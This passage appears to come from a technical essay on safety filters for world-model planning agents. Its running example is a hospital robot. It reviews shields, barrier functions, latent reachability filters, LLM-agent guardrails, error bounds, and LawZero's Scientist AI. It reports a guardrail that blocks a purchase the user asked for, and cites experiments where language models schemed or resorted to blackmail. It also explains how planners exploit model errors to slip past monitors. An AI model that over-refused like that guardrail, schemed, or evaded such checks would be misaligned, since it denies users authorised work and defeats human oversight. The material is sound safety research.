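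An algorithm first marks every state in which the bed has reached the robot. It then marks every state in which, whatever the robot does, some possible move of the bed leads to a marked state, and repeats this step until there are no new states to mark. If a bed appears when the robot is in cell 3, the robot can reverse out in three steps with the bed one cell behind, but if the robot is in cell 4, the bed catches it in cell 1. The shield is a table that lists, for every unmarked state, the actions that lead only to unmarked states. It can remove the forbidden actions before the planner chooses, or replace a forbidden choice afterwards.

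In this example the shield stops the robot at cell 3 even when no bed is in sight. To let the robot through, the engineers would have to add something to the model, such as a signal that the far door is shut. A shield also can't enforce "deliver at some point", because no finite delay breaks that rule, so the planner still has to make sure the delivery happens.

A control barrier function suits quantities that vary continuously, such as speed and distance. It assigns each state a number *B(s)* that is positive only in safe states. In every safe state, the robot must have some action *a* for which

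*B(f(s, a)) ≥ α·B(s)*

where *f* predicts the next state and *α* is a constant from 0 up to, but not including, 1. *B* can shrink, but only by a limited fraction per step, so it never becomes negative.

Let *d* be the robot's distance from a bed in metres, and let *B = d − 0.5*, so that the robot must stay at least half a metre away. Suppose it can set its speed *v* directly once a second, which makes the next distance *d − v*. With *α* = 0.8, the condition becomes *v ≤ 0.2(d − 0.5)*. The robot may drive at up to 1 metre per second when it is 5.5 metres away, 0.5 at 3 metres and 0.1 at 1 metre. If the planner proposes 1 metre per second throughout, the filter picks the closest permitted speed. The robot slows down gradually and keeps control of its steering, whereas a filter that switches to the backup would not intervene until the last moment and would then brake.

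The difficulty is finding a valid *B*. A heavy robot can't drop from 2 metres per second to 0.5 within a second, so at 3 metres from the bed it might have no action that meets the condition. *B* then has to depend on speed as well as distance. (When engineers do find a valid function, it can also serve as a proof of safety, provided the model is right.)

Reachability analysis computes a suitable function instead of relying on an engineer to guess it. It starts from a margin *ℓ(s)*, which is negative in states where harm has already occurred, and looks for a value function *V* that satisfies

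*V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }*

This value is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it does everything it can to stay safe. If *V* is negative, the robot can no longer avoid harm. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) calls the set of these states the backward reachable set. In the reach-avoid version of the analysis, the robot must also reach a target, such as the ward, without passing through a harmful state.

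Suppose the robot is 1 metre from a bed, moving towards it at 2 metres per second, and can brake at only 1 metre per second squared. It hasn't touched the bed, so *ℓ* is still positive, at 1. But it needs 2 metres to stop, so *V* = 1 − 2 = −1, and a collision is already certain. A filter therefore has to switch to the action with the highest *V* while *V* is still positive.

The shield's algorithm also works backwards from harm, using a finite list of states. Both methods become impractical as the environment gets more complicated. For example, one robot and five people on a floor divided into 1,000 cells have 10¹⁸ possible combinations of positions. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the similar example of a robot delivering packages in a warehouse among workers and forklifts. Delgrange notes that methods such as shielding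 and learned barrier functions assume an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need fully known dynamics, or don't scale to large environments.

### Safety filters in a learned world model

These obstacles are the reason to try a learned world model. SafeDreamer, an early system by Huang, Ji and colleagues (2024), added safety labels to the world model's training so that the planner and the safety check shared one latent state.

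*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) applied reachability analysis to latent states. The aim was for a robot arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. It is hard to write an equation for how sweets move in a soft bag, but easy to see in a photograph that they have spilled.

They recorded 1,300 attempts, of which 1,000 were random movements, 150 were careful lifts and 150 were demonstrations that spilled sweets. People labelled the images that showed a spill, and a classifier trained on these labels served as *ℓ*. The researchers then learned *V* and a safety policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model's predictions, so this step spilled no more sweets. At run time, the filter predicts the latent state the proposed action would produce. If *V* is above a threshold in that state,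 the arm carries out the action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

A controller that had learned from bad demonstrations spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled them in four, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. The filter didn't interfere with a good controller. It also worked with bags of a different colour, but it failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags were stiffer.

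In a simulated test, Nakamura and colleagues compared the latent filter with other ways of enforcing a limit. An arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. An agent that was only penalized for toppling blocks still toppled one in 36% of 50 trials. A filter based on a constrained Markov decision process estimated the risk of toppling and blocked actions whose risk exceeded a chosen level. With the level at 10%, the arm toppled a block in 28% of trials. At 5%, it toppled one in 22% but left the task unfinished in 70%. With the latent filter, it toppled one in 20% and never left the task unfinished. On one recorded sequence, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen over, but *V* was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

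This is good evidence that reachability analysis can work from camera images. But a one-in-five failure rate would be unacceptable in a hospital, and Nakamura and colleagues say that their method has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the value function may all contain errors. Training data would also be harder to collect in a hospital. The filter can prevent only outcomes that the world model can predict, so the model needs some examples of harm, which here came from the 150 demonstrations of spilling sweets. A hospital can't run a robot into patients to collect examples, so it would need dummies or simulation.

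A filter that switches between two policies can also keep an agent safe by stopping it from completing its task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) used the Skittles bag task again with a different controller, running 60 trials for each method. Without a filter, the arm spilled sweets in 62% of trials. A switching filter prevented every spill, but the arm then failed to lift the bag in 62% of trials, so the share of safe lifts stayed at 38%.

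They replaced the switch with a barrier condition and a search for the smallest correction. This didn't help at first, because the classifier's score jumped at the edge of failure and was almost the same for every action before that point. They retrained the classifier so that its score changed gradually, and trained the value function on the controller's ordinary actions as well as on cautious ones. The resulting filter also prevented all spills, and the arm lifted the bag safely in 80% of trials. The filter could check 7,600 actions in about 10 milliseconds, and if none passed, it applied the safety policy.

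Learned filters also weaken the claim in section 2 that a new limit takes effect from the next plan without retraining. The claim still holds if the hospital only changes a number, but a new kind of harm changes *ℓ*, and engineers then have to compute *V* again. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter that avoids this recomputation. It is trained to treat any image from the recorded data as a possible limit, so a user can later choose an image to show what to avoid. The user might choose a picture of a tipped-over medicine box, which would be ambiguous in the same ways as a goal picture. Other work, such as *When World Models Lie* (2026), adapts the filter to cases where the world model predicts wrongly.

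### Hazards that the latent state leaves out

A filter can react only to what its latent state contains. Mootz and colleagues measured the effect of this limit in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal past a randomly placed block. The block appears in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. Their world model was a JEPA that LeCun had helped to develop. They compared three filters. The first used the planner's latent state, the second followed SafeDreamer's approach of adding safety labels to the world model's training, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

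Each filter gives every proposed action a danger score, and the researchers set its threshold by conformal calibration. They took one hazardous action from each of 598 recordings that had not been used to build the filter, sorted the scores, and set the threshold at the 11th lowest. A new hazard of the same kind then has at most a 2% chance of scoring below the threshold and getting through.

| Where the filter gets its latent state | Safe actions blocked | Hazards involving the block let through | Reachable goals attained |
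|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's encoder | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| A world model trained with safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate safety encoder | 16% | 3% | 72% |

With no filter, the planner also attained 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. The filter with the separate encoder reduced these rates to 6% and 1% and, at least in this maze, did not lower the share of goals attained.

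The planner's encoder had discarded information about the block. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. Training the filter better can't fix this, because it receives almost identical numbers for both scenes and so can reject the hazardous action only by rejecting the safe one too.

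All three filters let through about 2% of hazards overall, as their calibration guaranteed. But the filter on the planner's latent state let through 15% of the hazards that the block caused. A hospital that judged a filter only by its overall rate might not notice that it failed to detect, say, low trolleys. The guarantee also covers only hazards like those in the recordings, which came from random actions. Section 3 showed that a planner's search tends to find a model's errors. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to planned actions for future work.

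### Predictive guardrails for agents that use computers

Researchers have begun to give LLM agents a similar check, often using a second language model as the world model to describe in words what an action would lead to. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to get a Python project running and decides to change the computer's main version of Python. This solves the immediate problem but breaks other software that depends on the old version. A guardrail that checks only the current screen would probably allow the change.

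In SafePred, the agent proposes an action, and the world model predicts its immediate result and its longer-term effect on the task. The world model then lists the written safety policies that these outcomes would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score. If the score is within a threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise it receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a maximum number of attempts. The published algorithm lacks the kind of fallback described above, because it specifies no safe action for when the attempts run out.

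Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent based on GPT-4o. The share of tasks that complied with the policies rose from 87% to 99% on one set of tests and from 54.8% to 97.6% on another, as judged by a language model. The agent also completed more tasks. SafePred's explanations and revised plans may have contributed more to these gains than its predictions did. When labeling single steps as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 89.5% for a guardrail without predictions.

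*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail for agents that operate phones. The guardrail describes the screen that would follow each tap and ends the task if it classifies the result as unsafe. On an agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B, it raised a combined score for safety and usefulness from 0.191 to 0.596. But such a guardrail can easily block too much. In one training example, the user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt, and a tap on the checkout button is labelled unsafe because it would lead to an unauthorised payment. The user asked for the purchase, so asking for confirmation would seem better than refusing.

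In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared using predictions as advice with using them to block actions. They tested four models on office-type computer tasks and simulated household tasks. When the models could consult the predictions but ignore them, the safety score on the computer tasks rose for two models and fell for the other two. When a gate blocked any action predicted to turn out badly, the score rose for all four, by 3 to 10 points out of 100. This supports hard limits over advice, but the gate used more than six times as much text processing, and three of the four models completed less of their work.

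On the household tasks, the gate raised the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe from 20% to 33% for one model and lowered it for the other three. Small differences in this share mean little, since one model's share fell from 27.5% to 22% when predictions were available as advice, even though it never consulted them.

The researchers also tampered with the predictions. Inverting them raised one model's safety score from 85 to 90 but lowered its task completion score from 82 to 14. A planning agent can use its predictions more easily because its search compares the predicted costs directly. But its guardrails can also make it look safer while it completes far fewer tasks, if the hospital counts only collisions.

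## What happens when the world model is wrong?

Suppose a cleaner has just mopped the corridor outside ward 6. The hospital robot's training data contained no wet floors, so its world model predicts that it can stop from full speed in 0.75 metres, as it does on a dry floor. The planner and the safety filter both use this prediction, so the planner finds a route within the 0.5% collision limit and the filter calculates that the robot can still brake in time. If the robot needs 1.5 metres to stop on the wet floor, it can hit a patient without breaking any limit in its calculations.

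Guardrails in a planning agent apply to predicted states, so they protect people only to the extent that the predictions are accurate. This is true even if the hospital has written its task cost and limits perfectly, as this section assumes.

### How small errors add up

A world model of a busy corridor has to predict probabilities, because people don't move on a schedule. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Suppose the model gives a 3% chance that someone steps out of a doorway in the next second, and the true chance is 3.1%. If no other event has a larger error, the distance is 0.001.

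Let this distance be at most *ε* at every step, in every state and for every action. For any event over *H* steps, such as a collision somewhere along a planned route,

*|P_model(event) − P_true(event)| ≤ Hε*

The reason is that if the model and the real corridor start from the same state, we can pair their random outcomes so that they agree at each step with probability at least 1 − *ε*. The chance that they have diverged by step *H* is then at most *Hε*, and a collision can happen in one but not the other only if they have diverged.

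With *ε* = 0.001 and 100 steps, the error can be as large as 0.1, so a route with a predicted risk of 0.1% might have a true risk of 10.1%. At 1,000 steps the bound reaches 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. (A slightly sharper bound, 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*H*, gives 0.63, which is still too loose to enforce a limit of 0.5%.) The nine-minute delivery in section 2 took 5,400 motor commands, so *ε* would have to be just under one in a million to keep the total error below 0.5%.

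The simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces to Kearns and Singh in 2002, gives a similar result for total cost. It uses a discount factor *γ*, so that each step's cost counts *γ* times as much as the previous one's. If the cost of a step lies between 0 and *c_max* and the model gets the costs themselves right, the predicted and true totals for any fixed way of acting differ by at most

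*γ ε c_max / (1 − γ)²*

A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead, with a maximum total of 100 *c_max*. For *ε* = 0.001, the bound is 9.9 *c_max*, about a tenth of the maximum. With the same *ε* and a factor of 0.999, which corresponds to about 1,000 steps, the bound is 99.9% of the maximum. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a tight bound, so better mathematics can't help much. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) suggests that improvements must come from how engineers train the model.

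These bounds count how often the model is wrong, but the size of an error can also grow. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bounds the distance between predicted and true outcomes after *H* steps by

*Δ(1 + K + K² + … + K^(H−1))*

where *Δ* is the largest error in one step and *K* is the largest factor by which a step can stretch the difference between two states. Suppose *Δ* is 1 centimetre and *H* is 100. If *K* = 0.9, the error never exceeds 10 centimetres. If *K* = 1 it can reach 1 metre, and if *K* = 1.1 it can reach about 1.4 kilometres. Braking is the good case, because robots with slightly different speeds all end up standing still. A trolley that clips a door frame is the bad case, because a centimetre decides whether it passes or spins round.

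These bounds describe the worst case. The actual harm may be smaller, because errors at different steps may cancel and many are unrelated to collisions. But the bounds also assume that the error is small in every state and for every action, whereas training only makes it small on average over the recordings. The survey describes a second version of the lemma that uses an average error instead of the worst one, but adds a term for how far the agent's behaviour departs from that in the recordings. This term can be large for a planner, because it is meant to find actions that may not be in the recordings.

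### Why a planner finds the errors

A planner tends to select plans whose risk the world model underestimates, just as it does with cost (Section 3). Suppose the planner compares 1,000 plans, each with a true collision risk of 1%, which is twice the limit. The model's estimate of each plan's risk has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

A plan passes the 0.5% limit if the model underestimates its risk by at least half a percentage point, or 1.67 standard deviations. This happens for 4.8% of plans, so about 48 of the 1,000 pass although none should. The lowest of 1,000 such errors is typically about 3.24 standard deviations below zero, which gives the best-looking plan an estimated risk of about 0.03%. The estimates are right on average, but the one the planner relies on is too low by a factor of more than 30. A stricter limit doesn't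 solve the problem, because even if the hospital accepted only plans with an estimated risk of zero or less, at least one would pass about 35% of the time.

The result is better when safe plans exist. If 100 of the 1,000 plans have a true risk of only 0.1%, about 91 of them pass, along with 43 of the other 900, so nearly a third of the accepted plans still break the limit. If the plans that break the limit are also the fastest, the planner will choose one of them.

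Real errors are correlated. Two plans that cross the same wet floor share any error in the model's estimate of its danger, so the search has fewer separate chances to find an underestimate. But if the model underestimates that danger, all the plans that cross the floor pass.

Ordinary tests of a world model can miss errors that mislead a planner. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) points out that these tests check predictions against recorded outcomes, while a planner must correctly compare actions that nobody has tried. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) explains that the planner's search concentrates on errors that are rare in the training data and so barely affect the average error.

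In the simulated door task from section 3, Tian and colleagues traced the planner's failures to the released training data. In the video frames, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions changed by only one. The world model learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal. The planner exploited the contradiction by choosing actions that were too large. After 10 rounds of search, 85% of a predicted cost difference between two candidate plans appeared in their true costs. After 20 rounds, only 44% did, and the rest was model error. When the researchers corrected the positions and trained the model further, the final plan's success rate rose from 39% to 82%.

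Limiting the actions to the range in the recordings helped less, raising success to 52%. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, it did not help, because most of the failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences whose results the model mispredicted.

An agent can also use its world model to evaluate a few sensible proposals instead of searching freely against it. *CriticJEPA* (2026) describes an agent that does this, with short corrections to the proposals. This resembles the quantilizer in section 4, which picks from a distribution that people already trust. The planner is less likely to exploit errors in the world model, but also less likely to find an unusual plan that is better than the proposals.

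### What the latent state leaves out

A world model can also be wrong because its latent state lacks the relevant information. Joint-embedding models drop unpredictable details, as section 2 described. LeCun defends this in his slides by arguing that detailed predictions become inaccurate or require too much computation over long periods, while abstract ones can stay accurate because they describe less. For example, the robot can predict that the main corridor will be crowded at noon without predicting each person's footsteps.

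This is a good defence of abstraction, but it doesn't show that training will drop the right details. The prediction error contains no term for harm. Suppose a child runs out of a doorway in one of every 10,000 recorded steps, and a model that ignores children makes an extra error of 1 on that step. Its average error rises by only 0.0001, so training will do little to correct it. An abstract state could still contain what a guardrail needs. Nobody can predict when a child will run out, but a model could predict that this happens more often outside the children's ward than outside the linen store. A latent state that kept this difference would be enough for the guardrail to slow the robot down.

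*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, addresses a related loss of information. An unstable mode is a direction in which a small deviation grows on its own, as when a tall trolley starts to tip. An encoder can discard every such mode and still predict its own next latent state well. The paper therefore adds a second network that must infer the whole sequence of actions from the first and last latent states, so training rewards the encoder for keeping the information that connects those states.

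This doesn't stop the latent state from losing information about things that the robot's actions don't affect. Mootz and colleagues used a world model of this improved kind in the maze experiment from section 5, and its latent state still omitted the block that was in the ball's way. Presumably the network could infer the pushes on the ball without information about the block's position.

They also measured how many safe actions a filter has to refuse when a latent state mixes safe and hazardous situations. They grouped similar latent states and actions into cells and calculated the share of safe actions whose cell also contained a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse at least this share to avoid accepting any recorded hazard. The share was about 96% for the planner's latent state and about 45% for the separate encoder they had trained only on safety labels. The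 figures depend on cell size, and a trained classifier can draw finer distinctions, but the separate encoder did better at every size they tried.

Sometimes the camera doesn't record the information the world model needs. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes an experiment in which a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax went above 72°C. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with both an infrared and a colour camera, but left it on the hotplate in 85% of trials with the colour camera alone.

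An engineer who designs a state by hand would include temperature, so the robot could track how uncertain it was. A learned latent state may not include temperature. Simple accuracy figures can hide this omission. A probe on the colour images correctly classified 87% of moments as safe or unsafe, but most moments were safe. The researchers estimated that the images contained only 22% of the information needed to tell safe moments from unsafe ones.

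Kim and colleagues then trained a model that received only colour images but had to predict infrared images too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although it tended to lift it too early and at widely varying temperatures. The model had learned that lifting the pan keeps the wax cool, but the colour images still didn't show how hot the wax was. Similarly, a hospital robot could learn that driving slowly protects glass bottles without being able to detect whether a closed box contains any.

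### Planning pessimistically

One remedy is to estimate where the model is unreliable and treat those situations as dangerous. Engineers can train several models separately, called an ensemble, and compare their predictions. The predictions should agree where the recordings contain plenty of examples, but may differ elsewhere.

Two methods from 2020 turned this into a rule for agents that learn from recordings alone. MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, treats a state and action as unknown if the ensemble disagrees too much about the result, and its planning model then ends the run with a large penalty. MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, adds a gradual penalty instead. In terms of cost, the agent minimises

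*ĉ(s, a) + λu(s, a)*

where *ĉ* is the predicted cost, *u* is the estimated uncertainty and *λ* is a weight. Like the penalties in section 5, this one works only if somebody chooses the weight well.

Suppose the hospital trains an ensemble of five models and accepts a plan only if all five estimate its risk at below 0.5%. In the best case, the models' errors are independent, and a plan with a true risk of 1% passes with a probability of about 1 in 4 million. The chance that any of the 1,000 plans passes is then about 1 in 4,000, but the test also rejects 38% of plans with a true risk of 0.1%. If all five models make the same errors, about 48 of the 1,000 plans pass, as with a single model.

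Models that learn from the same recordings will share many errors. On the door task, Tian and colleagues tried a penalty for disagreement among five predictors, and the final plan's success rate rose from 39% to 61%. Perhaps it rose no further because all five had learned from the same faulty positions. A different check raised it to 76%. A small network estimates from the predicted states how much total movement the actions between them should have contained, and the check penalizes the plan if it contains a different amount. This adds at most 3% to planning time and doesn't require retraining the world model. It brought no significant gain for planners that had rarely lost good plans, so engineers have to test whether they need it.

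### A safety filter that avoids unfamiliar states

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) builds this kind of pessimism into the latent safety filters described in section 5. The paper begins with a failure in a simulated car whose world model had no recordings of the car entering a forbidden area. The model predicted that if the car drove in, it would jump to a safe place outside.

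The predicted state looked ordinary, so a detector that examined only predicted states could easily miss the problem. In one test, a filter with such a detector recognised 56% of unsafe states. A version that examined the starting state and the action together recognised 87%, and the researchers' method recognised 95%.

Their method has to distinguish ignorance from chance. People may step out of a doorway at random however much data the robot has, and the filter shouldn't treat every doorway as unknown territory. Each model in the ensemble therefore predicts a probability distribution for the next latent state, and the uncertainty is

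*u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution)*

where *H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the models predict the same wide distribution, *u* is zero. If each predicts a narrow distribution in a different place, *u* is large.

The filter counts a state as a failure if it looks harmful or if *u* exceeds a threshold. Reachability analysis then works backwards from both kinds of failure, so the filter can act before the robot reaches a state where the model is unreliable. In 1,000 simulated trials, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three.

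| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Latent filter with uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% |

In a test with a real Jenga tower, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, and the new filter prevented more collapses than the old one. In simulation, though, the arm still failed in one trial in five. The researchers also say that the model's predictions can be wrong even when the state is familiar.

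In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal showed how such a filter can fail. They trained a model of a simulated car on 1,500 ordinary drives and then added a slippery area that made the car go 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's uncertainty hardly changed when the car entered this area, because its models all made the same wrong prediction. The car then hit an obstacle. The hospital's mopped corridor would be dangerous for the same reason, since the floor may look much like a dry one and the robot's actions are ordinary.

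Their alternative measures the gap between predicted and observed latent states, as Maes and colleagues did with LeWorldModel. When the gap grows, the filter considers a wider range of states around its next prediction and assumes the most dangerous one. They tested it on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and gave the world model outdated images. Their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the next-best filter. In simulation, the filter from Seo and colleagues had the fewest failures under such changes, but it often stalled because it treated so many states as unfamiliar.

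On the wet floor, though, the model's error may appear only when the robot brakes for a patient. Testing the brakes gently at the start of each corridor would let the filter measure the error while the robot still has room to stop.

### What calibration can guarantee

All of these filters need thresholds, which conformal calibration (section 5) sets from recorded examples. Its guarantee depends on which examples engineers use. Seo and colleagues had no examples of truly unfamiliar situations, so they calibrated on recordings of familiar ones. Their guarantee therefore limits how often the filter raises a false alarm in familiar situations, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar one.

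Kim and colleagues calibrated on failures instead. Their robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and a filter was supposed to stop it from spilling any. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the model that used only a camera gave a spill probability below 20%. After calibration with a target of 12%, the filter allowed a spill in 14% of trials with a full bottle, both with the camera-only model and with one that also used a touch sensor. Pouring was harmless when the bottle was empty, but the filter allowed it in only 18% of those trials with the camera alone, compared with 60% with the touch sensor. Calibration can make a filter more cautious when its model lacks information, but it can't supply that information.

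A stricter guarantee makes the filters refuse more safe actions. When Mootz and colleagues reduced the permitted share of missed hazards from 2% to 0.2%, the share of safe actions refused rose from 16% to 28% for the filter with the separate safety encoder, and from 30% to 67% for the filter on the planner's latent state.

The guarantee also doesn't cover actions that a planner has searched for (section 5). Suppose a filter misses 2% of randomly chosen hazardous actions. If the planner proposes 100 different hazardous actions and the filter's errors are independent, at least one gets through 87% of the time. The hospital could instead calibrate on hazardous actions that the planner has chosen, but it would have to recalibrate whenever engineers changed the planner or the filter.

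### Shorter plans

The last remedy is to plan only a few steps ahead and replan often, so that errors in position have less time to grow. This helped on the door task in section 3.

Replanning is less certain to help with rare harms. With *ε* = 0.001, a five-step plan can underestimate the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which is the hospital's entire limit. A trip of 100 steps contains 20 such plans, so the total can still be off by 10 percentage points, the same as for a single 100-step plan. Replanning helps when the robot can see that something unexpected has happened and has time to correct for it, as with a wrong turn, but it can't undo a harm such as knocking over a patient.

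A robot that looks only five steps ahead may also drive into a corridor too narrow to turn round in. To prevent this, engineers can require every short plan to end in a recoverable state (defined in section 5), but this relies on a predicted stopping distance, which may also be wrong.

The right horizon could also vary from place to place. In Delgrange's warehouse example, a robot that has learned mostly in the main corridor finds a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the recordings contained none of the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange proposes that an agent should keep estimating how accurate its model is in each area and limit how far ahead it plans accordingly. A hospital robot could then plan a whole trip through familiar corridors but only a metre or two at a time in a new basement passage. Until the robot had enough recordings of the passage, the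 verifier would mark the route as uncertified.

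## Can a world model predict without having goals of its own?

The prediction errors in section 6 came from chance, missing data or faulty recordings. Errors that all favoured the same outcome would be worse for a planning agent. Suppose the hospital robot's world model estimates the risk of a collision at 0.4% on route A and 0.6% on route B, when the true figures are 2% and 0.1%. With a limit of 0.5%, the planner rejects the safe route and takes the dangerous one. The planner has worked correctly, using the task cost and limit exactly as the hospital wrote them, but the world model's errors have in effect determined the route.

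In this section, a predictor has a goal if its predictions depart from the evidence in whatever way makes some outcome more likely, even if it has no feelings or wishes. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* uses the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. Engineers build in explicit agency openly, for example by writing a program loop that keeps a model working until a task is done. LawZero is a non-profit in Montreal founded by Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun.

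### How goals could get into a predictor

A world model might acquire goals by imitation. Language models learn to continue text, and people write to persuade, bargain and get what they want. LawZero argues that a model trained on this text also learns how people pursue goals, including staying alive. A world model trained only on corridor videos and motor commands has much less of this behavior to imitate. But some of the guardrails in section 5 used a language model as their world model, so the concern applies to them.

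Training a world model on the consequences of its predictions can also bias them. Suppose the hospital trains 20 versions of the world model, tries each for a week, and keeps the one with the fastest deliveries. If a version underestimates the danger of the main corridor, the robot takes route A, which is faster. The hospital will therefore tend to keep a version that underestimates the danger, even though nobody intended this. Reinforcement learning can apply the same pressure at every update.

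LawZero supports its account with experiments in which language models schemed or resorted to blackmail. It acknowledges that parts of these experiments were contrived and that the studies did not always identify where the behaviour came from. The experiments are better evidence that unintended goals can appear than that imitation and reinforcement learning cause them.

### A forecast with two right answers

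A prediction can also change what it predicts. Suppose the hospital publishes a daily forecast of the chance that its store will run out of saline. If the forecast is below 50%, the wards take only what they need, and the store runs out on 10% of days. If the forecast is 50% or more, the wards stock up early, and it runs out on 99% of days. Let *q* be the published probability and *r(q)* the probability that results from publishing it. A consistent forecast satisfies

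*q = r(q)*

Both 10% and 99% satisfy this equation, so a forecaster who always published either one would be right.

Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy measured after its forecast is published can even favour the forecast with the worse outcome. The expected squared error of a consistent forecast is *q(1 − q)*, which is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and about 0.01 for the 99% forecast. The reward therefore favours the 99% forecast, which empties the store, because a near-certain shortage is easier to predict. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a World Cup player for Brazil who predicts that his team will lose and then throws the game to make his prediction right.

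The robot's world model can influence events even if its predictions are never published, because the planner acts on them. If the model wrongly predicts that a corridor is crowded, the planner avoids the corridor, so the robot never records that it was empty.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

LawZero's proposed solution is a system called Scientist AI. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions available to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, all else being equal. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. They argue that removing any one pillar makes a system much less dangerous, so their design keeps intelligence and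 limits the other two.

A robot's world model also seems to have few ways to affect the world, because it outputs only predictions. But the planner turns those predictions into movements, so the robot's safety would depend mostly on the world model having no goals of its own.

The central component of Scientist AI is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Before training, a process called contextualization sorts the data into factual claims and acts of communication. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven results count as factual. The process records almost everything else as something a particular source said at a particular time. If a porter writes "the service corridor is clear", the process records that the porter wrote this at 9:40, which is true even if a bed is blocking the corridor. Whether the corridor is clear becomes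 a latent variable, which the Predictor has to infer.

The Predictor's training target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a hypothesis once the data are taken into account:

*P(hypothesis | data) ∝ P(hypothesis) × P(data | hypothesis)*

Suppose the corridor is clear 80% of the time. The porter reports it as clear in 95% of the cases when it is clear and 30% of the cases when it isn't. If the porter writes that the corridor is clear, the probability that it is clear rises to 0.76/(0.76 + 0.06), or about 93%. A thousand copies of the message would add nothing if the Predictor could tell that they were copies, whereas a model trained to imitate text might become more likely to repeat the claim. Users would ask the Predictor questions in the factual form to get its estimate of what is true rather than of what a person would say.

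A second component generates hypotheses and explanations, and the Predictor estimates how probable they are. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that this component doesn't have to be neutral as long as the Predictor is. A planning agent divides work in a similar way between its planner and its world model.

### Keeping consequences out of the training

LawZero calls its main training rule consequence invariance. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires engineers to train the Predictor on a fixed dataset. Training may not reward a version of the Predictor for the effects of using its predictions, and engineers may not choose between versions on that basis. This rules out the hospital's week-long trials. The hospital could add recordings from those weeks to a later dataset as evidence about its corridors, but it couldn't keep a version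 for producing fast deliveries.

In a talk about the project, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) rules out reinforcement learning on prediction errors that arise in the real world. LeCun's design may conflict with this rule, because it lets reinforcement learning adjust the world model after a failed prediction.

For self-fulfilling predictions, the Predictor would answer hypothetical questions such as "If the hospital published 99%, how likely would a shortage be?" A separate program, the scaffold, would compare the answers, find that 10% and 99% are both consistent, and choose between them by an explicit rule that people could inspect, such as preferring the less harmful outcome. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem.

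Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically, using symmetries between possible futures. In their example, a point moves one step left or right along a line. Its chance of moving right equals the published forecast, provided the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a predictor could steer the point by choosing which one to publish. It could bring the point to position 10 by forecasting 75% whenever the point was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above.

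Left and right are otherwise interchangeable here, so an invariant predictor must treat them as mirror images. If *f(z)* is its forecast at position *z*, then

*f(−z) = 1 − f(z)*

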